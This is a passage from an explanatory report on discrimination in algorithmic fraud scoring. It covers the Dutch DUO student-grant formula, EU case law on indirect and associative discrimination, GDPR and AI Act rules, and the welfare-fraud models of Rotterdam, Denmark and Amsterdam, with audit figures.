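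The researchers applied the method to 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out those with unknown risk, and it produced three clusters. They then used Statistics Netherlands' counts to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Typical students in the cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
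| Higher professional students | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, often near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The third cluster matches the group that the first audit identified. But the researchers formed the clusters from the same three features that determine the score, so the clusters were bound to reflect much of the formula. An auditor who found that vocational students living near their parents got high scores would still need outside knowledge to connect this with migration, and fewer than half of the students in the cluster had a non-European background. The clustering also covered only the score, so it could not detect the larger disparity in the staff's choices. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for experts, who must then judge whether a cluster points to discrimination.

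### A rule that nobody optimised

People wrote the DUO formula by hand, without an algorithm to search for the features or weights that would best predict misuse. DUO considered changing the formula when most of higher education lost the grant in 2015, but left it unchanged. The case therefore shows that a proxy can shift a system towards a protected group, but not that a search for accuracy caused the shift. The pilot came closest to such a search, because officials revised their warning signs after seeing what investigators found. If the 934 students behind the weights were people whom investigators already suspected, the weights may simply have reproduced those suspicions.

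DUO measured how well the whole process worked. It found misuse by 38.9 percent of the students it selected in 2014, apparently counting some whom inspectors could not visit, compared with 3.6 percent in that year's random sample. The difference is large, but these figures are not enough to determine how much of it came from the score and how much from the staff's choices, or whether all three features were useful.

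Algorithm Audit later used the random samples to test each feature separately. Misuse did not differ significantly by age in either sample, and it differed significantly by type of education in 2014 but not in 2017. The samples of 387 and 293 students contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so the tests could have missed real differences. The government accepted that DUO had too little evidence for using type of education and told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that it was not a justified criterion.

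Training a model on DUO's findings might well have made the disparity worse, because students with a non-European background accounted for 86 percent of the misuse found in 2014. Welfare agencies elsewhere did train models on the results of past investigations.

The Dutch tax authorities introduced a model for detecting childcare benefit fraud in 2013. According to Amnesty International, the model used "non-Dutch nationality" as a criterion that raised a person's chance of investigation, which Amnesty called direct discrimination. The model also had a self-learning element that led it to focus on lower-income households. The wider childcare benefits scandal harmed tens of thousands of people and brought down the government in January 2021. Removing nationality would have dealt with the most obvious problem in that model, but DUO's formula had no such criterion. When DUO reviewed its formula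 because of the scandal, it checked only for direct discrimination and found none.

### Compensation and the call for a halt

The education minister stopped DUO from using the formula in June 2023 and ordered it to select students at random. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. In November it promised to reverse every decision since 2012 that had relied on the system and to repay the students. By then DUO had scored more than 350,000 people, and the state announced €61 million in compensation, according to Holstege and colleagues.

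Under European law, a disparity like this can be lawful if the agency can justify it. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had no objective justification and had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked (PONT Data&Privacy, *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach*, 2024).

Random selection avoids the disparity in who gets a visit but finds far less misuse. At the misuse rate in the 2014 sample, DUO would have needed about 34,000 checks to find the 1,240 cases it recorded that year. This difference in yield is the main argument for profiling. When the government apologised, it also announced plans to bring back a redesigned "risk-based" system.

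On May 7, 2026, the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) called on the government to end its current uses of data-driven profiling and limit the practice's spread. The commission does not object to collecting data on people in general, which it says can help expose inequality. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. The commission acknowledged that stopping would significantly affect government agencies. It also criticised DUO for not looking hard enough for alternatives to the algorithm, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

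On June 10, member of parliament Beckerman (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* that the government carry out the recommendations. In its initial reply, a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government took no position on a halt. It said it would respond to the profiling advice together with the commission's final report.

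## European law on indirect discrimination and discrimination by association

Indirect discrimination in European Union law depends on a rule's effects. It is therefore no defence that DUO's formula used no data on where a student's family came from, or that Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual staff were prejudiced. EU law also protects some people who suffer because of someone else's protected trait, which matters for models that use data about a person's contacts.

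### Direct and indirect discrimination

Two EU directives, which member states must write into national law, contain many of the main rules. Directive 2000/43 deals with race and ethnic origin and covers work, education, social protection and the supply of goods and services. Directive 2000/78 deals with religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Neither lists policing among the areas it covers.

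Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected trait. The law allows only narrow exceptions, such as genuine requirements of a job. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion or practice puts people with the trait at a particular disadvantage. Whoever uses the criterion or practice can defend it by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

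In a 2012 case that Holstege and colleagues cite, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found that pension rules based on part-time work discriminated indirectly against women, because women made up more than 80 percent of Spain's part-time workers. The rules did not mention sex, and nobody had to prove an intent to harm women.

### Accuracy as a justification

A Bulgarian case about electricity meters shows how demanding the justification test can be. In 1999 and 2000 an electricity company put the meters in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, while its meters elsewhere were at 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained that she couldn't read her meter to check bills she thought were too high. A Bulgarian court asked the CJEU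 how to interpret the race directive. In such references, the CJEU explains EU law and the national court decides the case.

In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the CJEU accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that placing the meters high up probably helped. But the company also had to prove how much tampering there had been and why a major risk remained, and calling the problem "common knowledge" was not enough. The Bulgarian court then had to consider less restrictive methods. According to Bulgaria's equality commission, other electricity companies had returned their meters to a normal height and prevented tampering in other ways.

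Even if no other method worked as well, the harm could still be disproportionate to the aim. The CJEU thought the harm probably was disproportionate, because the practice cast everyone in the district as a potential offender when most had apparently done nothing wrong. The Bulgarian court never had to rule on this because the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative, which litigated the case.

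A designer who says that a feature improves accuracy has met only part of the test for justifying indirect discrimination. Accuracy is a means to an aim, such as catching fraudsters. If the label is a sound measure of fraud, higher accuracy in testing suggests that the feature is an appropriate means. To show that the feature is also necessary, the designer has to compare the model with alternatives, including one without the feature.

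Suppose, in the earlier example of an agency looking for a secret group, the members' contacts nearly all belong to one ethnic minority. Model B, which uses data on contacts, finds 50 more members than Model A, but most of the people it selects are contacts. If Model A's precision stayed the same on a longer list, it would find as many members as Model B by selecting 2,200 people instead of 2,000. About 110 of them would be contacts, compared with 1,400 of those Model B selects. Precision usually falls further down a list, so the agency would probably need more than 200 extra checks, but a court could still find that using Model A with the extra checks was a less harmful way to achieve the aim.

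Under CHEZ, unlike in American lending cases, a court can rule against even the most effective method available. But CHEZ concerned a blunt, district-wide measure for which the company offered almost no evidence, so it gives little guidance on how much disadvantage a court would accept from a model that clearly worked better than the alternatives.

### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

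Accuracy is generally no defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU ruled that charging men and women different insurance premiums was incompatible with equal treatment, although sex helps to predict claims. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) argues that some algorithms discriminate directly even though they use only neutral features. Direct discrimination in the EU does not require intent, unlike disparate treatment in the United States.

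Weerts and colleagues base their argument on cases in which the courts found a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected trait. For example, the CJEU has treated a decision based on pregnancy as sex discrimination. They turn this into two conditions, using Tschantz's terms. The first is proxy capacity, which here means that the feature, or set of features, is inextricably linked to the trait. The second is proxy use, which means that the feature significantly influenced the person's worse result. Most proxies would fail the first condition, because an ordinary correlation is not an inextricable link.

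Courts have not settled how close the link between the criterion and the trait must be. Judges in the United Kingdom require everyone whom the criterion disadvantages to have the trait. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The link was close enough because everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man, even though it disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64. The CJEU has been more flexible. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could be direct discrimination, even though the ban would also have affected someone with a large political badge. Its reason was that some religions require a head covering.

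Weerts and colleagues conclude that the courts look for a deterministic relationship, in which the person would not have had the feature without the trait. Their example uses records of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one were men, and the categories "husband" and "wife" depend on sex by definition. A model that penalised husbands would almost certainly meet this test. All 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but that is a small sample, and the CJEU held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that country of birth does not in itself establish ethnic origin.

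Combinations of features are harder to assess than single features. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls 30 years ago. Neither having attended the school nor being over 50 reveals a person's sex, but everyone over 50 who attended the school is a man. A model can find combinations like this without its designers noticing.

An auditor who searches many combinations of features and many subgroups will also find some close links by chance. Showing that the deployed model uses a combination is even harder, because the auditor cannot simply change one value and watch the score. In a photograph, for example, no single value represents skin colour, so the auditor would need pictures that differed only in skin colour. It is also unclear how large a set of features the courts would treat as one proxy.

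If the courts do require a deterministic link, most of the proxies described so far can only lead to indirect discrimination. Even type of education, the strongest proxy in DUO's formula, was far from a perfect predictor of a student's origin. A model that combines hundreds of weak correlations, such as slightly gendered browsing habits, may reconstruct a trait almost perfectly, and its owner could still argue that the result is justified.

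A weak proxy can still lead to direct discrimination if someone chose it because of the trait. The CJEU said that the Bulgarian company would have discriminated directly if the residents' ethnic origin had determined its decision, even though some residents were not Roma. Evidence of this included the company's practice of raising meters only in mainly Roma districts and its claims in other cases that Roma did most of the tampering. The same would apply to a designer who picks a postcode because of beliefs about its residents' ethnicity. Weerts and colleagues leave such cases aside because these depend on a decision-maker's thinking, which is hard to translate to a trained model.

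### Harm because of someone else's trait

Ms Coleman, a legal secretary at a British law firm, brought the leading case on discrimination by association. In 2002 she had a son with a serious breathing condition, and she became his main carer. She left the firm in 2005 and claimed that it had forced her out. She said it had refused to give her old job back after maternity leave, called her "lazy" when she asked for time off to care for her son, and threatened to dismiss her for lateness. She also said the firm had treated parents of children without disabilities better. An employment tribunal assumed that all this was true so that it could first find out whether the law covered her.

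In *S. Coleman v Attridge Law and Steve Law* (2008), the CJEU held that the ban on direct disability discrimination does not protect only disabled people, as the British, Greek, Italian and Dutch governments had argued. The principle of equal treatment applies "not to a particular category of person but by reference to the grounds" listed in the directive. If Coleman's employer treated her worse because her child was disabled, the ground was disability, whoever suffered the harm. A narrower reading would have made the directive less effective. Coleman still had to establish facts that suggested discrimination. Her employer would then have had to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with disability or with her association with a disabled person.

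Nikolova, the Bulgarian shopkeeper, was not Roma. The meters in her district were allegedly mounted high up because most residents were Roma, so the CJEU extended the reasoning in Coleman to her. It held that the race directive protects people who suffer alongside an ethnic group without belonging to it, whether the discrimination is direct or indirect.

In *G.L. v AB SpA* (C-38/24, 2025), the CJEU applied the same principle to indirect disability discrimination at work. A woman who supervised an underground station in Italy had a severely disabled son with a care programme at a fixed time each afternoon. Station staff worked rotating shifts. She asked for a permanent morning shift, but her employer offered only temporary adjustments. Unlike Coleman, she objected to the effect of an ordinary working arrangement and did not have to show that her employer had treated her worse because of her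 son's disability.

The CJEU held that the ban on indirect discrimination covers an employee who is at a disadvantage because she provides the care her disabled child needs. It relied on the directive's ban on any discrimination "whatsoever", its decision in CHEZ, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the United Nations convention on disability. It also ruled that employers must make reasonable adjustments for such carers. The Italian court still has to check that meeting the woman's request would not have been a disproportionate burden, according to the CJEU's press release, *Discrimination at work* (2025).

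Spinoy (2026) welcomes the Bervidi ruling and notes that it seems to change the CJEU's position on adjustments. In Coleman, the court had said that the duty to make adjustments applied only to disabled workers. In Bervidi, it explained that nobody had asked it about adjustments for carers in Coleman, and that neither the Charter nor the convention had bound the EU at the time.

The 2025 ruling does not bind courts in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, but the law firm HSF Kramer expects that claimants may still cite it. The Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination "because of a protected characteristic", without specifying whose, but its original section on indirect discrimination refers to a characteristic of the claimant. In *Ms V Whitehall v Dorset County NHS Foundation Trust*, the Employment Tribunal described the difficulty of reconciling CHEZ with that wording.

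Since January 2024, section 19A of the Act has also protected people without the trait who suffer substantively the same disadvantage as people who have it. A shopkeeper in Nikolova's position would probably qualify, since her meter was mounted as high as her neighbours' meters, but a carer might not, because the same shift pattern can cause different difficulties for a disabled worker and the parent of a disabled child.

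### Applying the doctrine to network features

Suppose an insurer's model raises a customer's score because many of the people she calls are Roma. If the model uses their ethnicity as an input, she can claim direct discrimination even if she is not Roma herself, because she is harmed on the ground of their ethnic origin.

A real model is more likely to count how many of a customer's contacts have a record of fraud. That feature is neutral on its face. But if investigators have checked Roma customers more often than others, Roma customers will tend to know more people with such records. The feature would then put them at a particular disadvantage, and the insurer would have to justify using it. An accuracy figure based on the same investigations would be weak evidence for that justification, because the labels would share the investigations' bias.

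CHEZ leaves some doubt about who else could bring a claim. If a network feature flags 8 percent of 10,000 customers from an ethnic minority and 2 percent of 90,000 others, it flags 800 people from the minority and 1,800 from outside it. The 800 can argue indirect discrimination. Among the 1,800, those flagged because of friends or relatives in the minority have a good argument by analogy with Nikolova. Those flagged only because of contacts outside the minority have a weaker one, because their disadvantage comes from the same rule but has no connection with the minority. The CJEU has not had to distinguish between these last two groups, because Nikolova's whole district received the same treatment, and the Italian mother's difficulty came directly from caring for her son.

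Suppose the model flags a man because he shared a garage with a convicted fraudster, and that this feature affects every protected group equally. As in American law, a fraud conviction is not a protected trait, so he has no claim under either directive, however weak the evidence against him. The CJEU's criticism of treating a whole district as suspects does not help him, because it was part of the court's assessment of ethnic discrimination, and the directives contain no general right to be free from suspicion by association.

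The law therefore covers only some of the people a network feature adds to a model's targets. If suspects' contacts are ethnically mixed, a model can start selecting people merely because they know a suspect without breaking either directive.

### Sensitive data that others can infer

Data protection law can apply even when no group is at a disadvantage. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Holstege and colleagues point out that, unlike the equality directives, Article 9 covers political opinions and trade union membership but not age or gender. It has exceptions, such as explicit consent and substantial public interest.

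The CJEU has extended these restrictions to some information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian ethics commission that published officials' declarations of interests online. The court held that the name of a spouse or partner could reveal an official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules applied. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine counts as health data, even though the buyer may be ordering for someone else.

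These rulings suggest that a record of a relationship can be sensitive data, but they do not settle how the law treats a model that combines hundreds of ordinary features. If data counted as sensitive whenever someone could infer ethnicity from them, many postcodes and shopping histories would qualify, and few large datasets would fall outside the restrictions. If they counted only when someone drew the inference, a model could still use the same information, provided it never explicitly estimated ethnicity.

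Article 9 of the GDPR also restricts the data on ethnicity that auditors can collect. The EU's AI Act, in its 2024 text, allows the use of special-category data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues say it remains uncertain how this exception fits with the GDPR.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems that pose greater risks. Its Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, covering many systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

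Companies that develop high-risk systems will have duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. The data governance rules require them to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, and to check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A developer that used arrests as a label for offending would have to address the difference between the two. But the duty to examine data does not limit how far the people selected may differ from the stated target.

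These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament adopted amendments in June, and Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the date to December 2, 2027 for most Annex III systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties are unchanged. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and thinks the amendments mainly provided more time.

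Some other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Because of the word "solely", police systems that also use evidence of a person's conduct can fall outside the ban. Rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026.

Under the Act, an organisation that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the developer's obligations, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. An agency that bought a tool for offering help and used it to choose whom to investigate could therefore have to meet those obligations.

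A formula like DUO's may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The equality directives, however, already apply to both human-written formulas and trained models, within the areas of life they cover.

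## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam, Denmark and Amsterdam

Rotterdam trained a model on the results of past investigations, whereas DUO's officials wrote their formula by hand. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and it typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, but investigators went into other people's homes and counted their toothbrushes.

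The consultancy Accenture helped build the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, asked dozens of cities for access to such models, and only Rotterdam released the model itself. The city withheld the training data for privacy reasons but accidentally left records from it in the code of a file of charts. The records didn't include names or show who had broken the rules.

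### What Rotterdam's model learned from

The label recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a person's benefit unlawful. This included both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes, such as failing to report a new housemate in time, so the label fits the city's description of the target, "unlawfulness", better than it fits fraud. A model trained on it cannot distinguish someone who cheats from someone who misunderstands a form, and people with poor Dutch may well misunderstand more forms.

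The training data covered 12,707 people, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of an article that Lighthouse Reports produced with *WIRED*. About half of them had broken the rules, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. The rates differed because the city had chosen only some of the people in the training data at random, and had investigated others after anonymous tips or as part of a "theme", such as all the men in one postcode.

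Mixing random checks with checks based on tips can create a false pattern in the data. Suppose that 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women break the rules. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 breaches, then checks 1,000 women after tips that are right half the time and finds 500. A model trained on these results would rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, even if every finding was correct. Rotterdam declined to say how it had selected the people in the real data, so outsiders don't know which groups this affected.

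The model used 315 features. None recorded race, ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 concerned language, including how well a person spoke and wrote Dutch. One gave the person's language as a number. About half the people had a "0" there, and the city did not know what the 0 meant. Other features recorded a person's age, sex, children, housemates, district, money problems, the length of their latest relationship and the number of emails they had sent the city.

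Another 54 features came from caseworkers' judgements of people, including their appearance and attitude. The system turned some written comments into a 1 if the caseworker had entered anything and a 0 if the field was blank. "Shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". A blank field could also indicate poor Dutch, because caseworkers commented less often on the attitude of people who spoke it poorly. In the journalists' tests, this slightly raised the score of a typical migrant worker.

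The city combined the features using a gradient boosting machine, which builds a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine questions, such as whether they have children, and each new tree is meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Rotterdam's model added up the results of 500 trees and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because a later question can depend on the answer to an earlier one, the same trait may raise one person's score and lower another's.

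All this data brought only a modest gain. An internal evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21 percent of cases, the model would find one in about 32 percent. In 1,000 investigations, it would find 105 more breaches than random selection, but about 685 of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". The city replied in effect that, from 2018 to 2021, it had ended or reclaimed benefits more often when the model chose the person to investigate. Mitchell and the city can both be right, since a model that ranks people poorly overall can still do somewhat better than chance at the top of its list.

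### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse Reports ran the model on the leaked records and counted a score as high-risk if it was in the top 10 percent, as the city's own code did. The journalists first compared real groups, such as parents and people without children. They then made copies of the full set of records, changing only one trait between copies, so that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, for example. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from how the model used that trait.

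The two comparisons could give different results. Parents were about twice as likely as other people to be high-risk, but when the journalists changed everyone's record to show one child, the share at high risk was only 1.09 times the usual 10 percent. Most of the gap between real parents and others therefore came from traits associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The pattern was reversed for sex. Changing every record to female produced 1.25 times as many high-risk scores as changing every record to male, but the real women's average score was only 0.01 higher than the men's because other traits partly cancelled the effect.

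Language had a larger effect. Setting all the language features to poor Dutch for everyone produced 2.2 times as many high-risk scores as setting them to good Dutch. Age had the largest effect, moving the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher. People under 27 should have made up about 880 of the training records but accounted for only 52. The model therefore had a weak basis for scoring that age group, although scores also fell with age among older people, for whom it had far more examples.

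The journalists also built two typical profiles: "Sara", a single mother short of money, and "Yusef", a migrant from Iraq. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed a few of his traits one at a time. In the table, 30,000 is the riskiest position, and people above 27,000 are likely to face investigation.

| Change | Position as "Sara" | Position as "Yusef" |
|---|---|---|
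| None | 16,815 | 16,815 |
| First | Is a woman: 21,357 | Speaks Arabic and not Dutch: 20,211 |
| Second | Has two children: 23,491 | Has housemates in a mostly migrant district: 25,456 |
| Third | Is single after a long relationship: 26,758 | Has a caseworker who doubts he will find a job: 28,746 |
| Fourth | Struggles to pay bills: 28,717 | – |

The positions are estimates. The city did not supply everyone's scores, so the journalists simulated 30,000 from the average and spread it provided. Simulated scores bunch in the middle, where a small change moves a person past thousands of others. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes, because the model combines traits. The end points are more informative than the steps. They show that a few ordinary facts about someone's life could put them on the list. When the journalists combined the profiles and made everyone in the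 records a migrant mother, the model classified more than 26 percent as high-risk, over five times the share when everyone was a single Dutch man.

Some of the invented people may have had combinations of traits that rarely occur, such as being over 60 with a small child. The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic records and mostly got similar results. More seriously, they never received the labels, so they could show that the model scored young people or migrants higher, but could not check whether those groups broke the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them.

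These tests show that the finished model was skewed and used the features in question, but not that adding those features changed who was selected. A model trained without the language data might have relied on district and housemates instead and produced much the same list. Rotterdam could have found out, since it retrained the model every year and changed its choice of features four times. Lighthouse Reports had only the version from 2020 and 2021, which shared 70 percent of its features with the first version.

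### Rotterdam's search for acceptable features

In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology") that the model's use of low literacy as a proxy could bias its results. It also found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms. Rotterdam removed some proxies but kept others, and suspended the model later that year. The model's code included a test for whether it over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status. The city said it had never run that test but had found similar imbalances by other means.

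Rotterdam's public register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, gives February 2022 as the model's end date. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, date it to 2023, after the journalists published their findings. They argue that the city could have identified the bias before using the model by examining the categories in its data and their history in Dutch welfare policy. The register also states that the model did not process age or health, which cannot be true of the final version, because age was its most important feature.

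Rotterdam then tried to build a replacement and set out its plan in a January 2023 privacy assessment, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)*. The new model would learn only from people the city had selected at random, which would prevent the false pattern in the tips example. The city claimed that such a model would beat random selection "by definition". That doesn't follow, because a model can learn from a representative sample and still predict badly.

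Designers would also measure how strongly each feature correlated with protected traits and drop any feature with a correlation of 0.3 or more. Like Sharma's test, this would remove obvious proxies but could miss weak ones that reveal a person's origin only in combination. As a second check, which could catch this, the city planned to compare the people on the final list with all recipients. If 40 percent of recipients were women, 40 percent of those selected should be too.

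The project ended without a usable model. The Municipality of Rotterdam said it could not rule out that the data contained information related to nationality or origin. Almost nobody could rule that out for a detailed set of personal records, so even a harmless model would be unlikely to meet the condition the city had set itself.

*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the more permissive view of a committee convened by Algorithm Audit, which judged individual features from Rotterdam's model. The committee would allow age, missed appointments, late paperwork and living with a partner or housemates. It rejected sex, postcode, low literacy, number of children, ADHD, visits to a psychologist, assertiveness and professional appearance. It thought this type of model was too complex to explain to the people selected, and wanted cities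 to keep checking some people at random so that a model's selections would not simply reinforce themselves.

The committee's list would have removed many of the features that moved Sara and Yusef up the ranking. But the committee accepted age, the strongest influence on the scores, and housemates, who can affect how much benefit a person is due. It would also allow more features if the city used the checks to offer help than if it treated the people selected as suspects.

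Rotterdam has since clarified that one alderman, a member of the city's executive, is now responsible for the governance of its algorithms, while others are responsible for particular uses (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

### Family and foreign ties in Denmark

Rotterdam's model used only the city's own welfare records. Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), links national registers that cover recipients and the people they live with or are related to. The data include addresses, moves, citizenship, birthplace, family relationships, work, income, health and education. UDK's models use these data to produce lists of people to investigate for fraud or error. UDK reportedly had about 60 such models in 2019. It gave Amnesty International redacted documents on four of them.

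Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) reports that some of the models use the size and make-up of a household, and signs that people live together, to search for unusual households. The law does not clearly define what counts as unusual. One of these models, Really Single, predicts a recipient's relationship status, because single people can receive more under some pension and child benefit schemes.

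These ties affect what a person is owed more directly than the contacts in the insurance fraud models do. But people can live in an unusual household without hiding a partner, as when grandparents live with their grandchildren or a disabled person lives with a carer.

Searching for unusual households can single out a minority even if its members commit no more fraud than anyone else. Suppose 95,000 recipients belong to a majority in which 2 percent live in large households, and 5,000 belong to a minority in which 30 percent do. A model that flags large households would flag 1,900 people from the majority and 1,500 from the minority. The minority would make up 5 percent of recipients but 44 percent of those flagged.

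The Model Abroad addresses the concern that people may move away and keep collecting Danish benefits. It scores the strength of a recipient's ties to each foreign country, using data on periods of living abroad, departures and arrivals, marital status, number of children, homes and vehicles abroad, and benefits received. UDK states in its documents that it does not use foreign ties directly to identify fraud. According to Amnesty International, however, UDK uses the scores to find groups with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and prioritizes them for investigation.

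Owning a house abroad is some evidence that a person lives there. Giving priority only to ties outside the European Economic Area is harder to justify, because a pensioner can move to Spain as easily as to Turkey. There may be a practical reason, such as better exchange of data within Europe, but the published summary of the documents doesn't give one. Amnesty International argues that using citizenship and related data is direct discrimination. It also objects that the model rates ties as medium or strong by comparing recipients with each other instead of applying a fixed standard. If UDK sets the levels by percentile, the model will always rate some people's ties as strong, even if everyone's ties are weak.

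UDK and the employment ministry disputed specific findings. Amnesty International had also argued that the models amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans. Social scoring broadly means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm. UDK replied that its checks have a clear purpose, are proportionate and lawful, and are meant to ensure people receive the correct payments. NNIT, a company that develops models to the specifications of UDK's administrator, told Amnesty International that its contracts were confidential, according to an article published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

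UDK refused requests for the data needed to test the models for bias, so the Danish case provides less evidence than Rotterdam about who is selected. The documents show that family and foreign ties are inputs, and that one model's scores direct investigators towards people with ties outside Europe. They do not show how many people from each group UDK flagged, how many of those flagged had done anything wrong, or how the lists would change without those inputs.

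### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications, and anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. The model had only 15 features, none of which recorded sex, ethnicity or any other protected trait. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to show how each feature affects a score.

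The labels still came from past investigations and recorded whether an application had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model could therefore have learned caseworkers' prejudices.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results broken down by group. The following figures compare Dutch citizens with other applicants under the original model.

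| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against applicants without Dutch citizenship, and the last row suggests the opposite. All four can be true because the experts judged that a larger share of the non-Dutch applications needed investigation (the table implies about 60 percent, against 47 percent of the Dutch ones). The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst. They were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as applicants with a Western nationality.

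To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. Suppose the training data contain 100 applicants from each group, and that 60 of the non-Western and 50 of the Western applicants needed investigation. Under a standard weighting method, each of those 60 non-Western applicants counts as 0.92 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.125. Each of the 50 Western applicants who needed investigation counts as 1.1, and each of the other 50 as 0.9. In the weighted data, 55 percent of each group needed investigation, so nationality alone no longer helps to predict the label.

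On the test data, the correction gave the two groups almost the same share of wrongly flagged applicants, but the gap in the table's last measure grew. One way to reduce wrong flags in a group is to flag only its strongest cases, which makes those flags more reliable than the other group's. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

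From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all new applications. This time, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to be warranted than those started by caseworkers. The city shelved the project that November. A 2025 story republished by the Pulitzer Center reported that officials had followed emerging best practice and still found the system neither fair nor effective.

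The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. If 7 percent of applicants deserved investigation, and the scores were correct for data in which half did, an application with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9 percent chance of deserving it. Amsterdam could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The correction was designed for patterns in old cases, and the new applicants may have been different.

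Comparing the model with the caseworkers is also difficult. In the earlier test, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. The original model therefore shifted the burden towards non-Dutch applicants. During the pilot, the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so there were no human decisions from the same period to compare with the model's.

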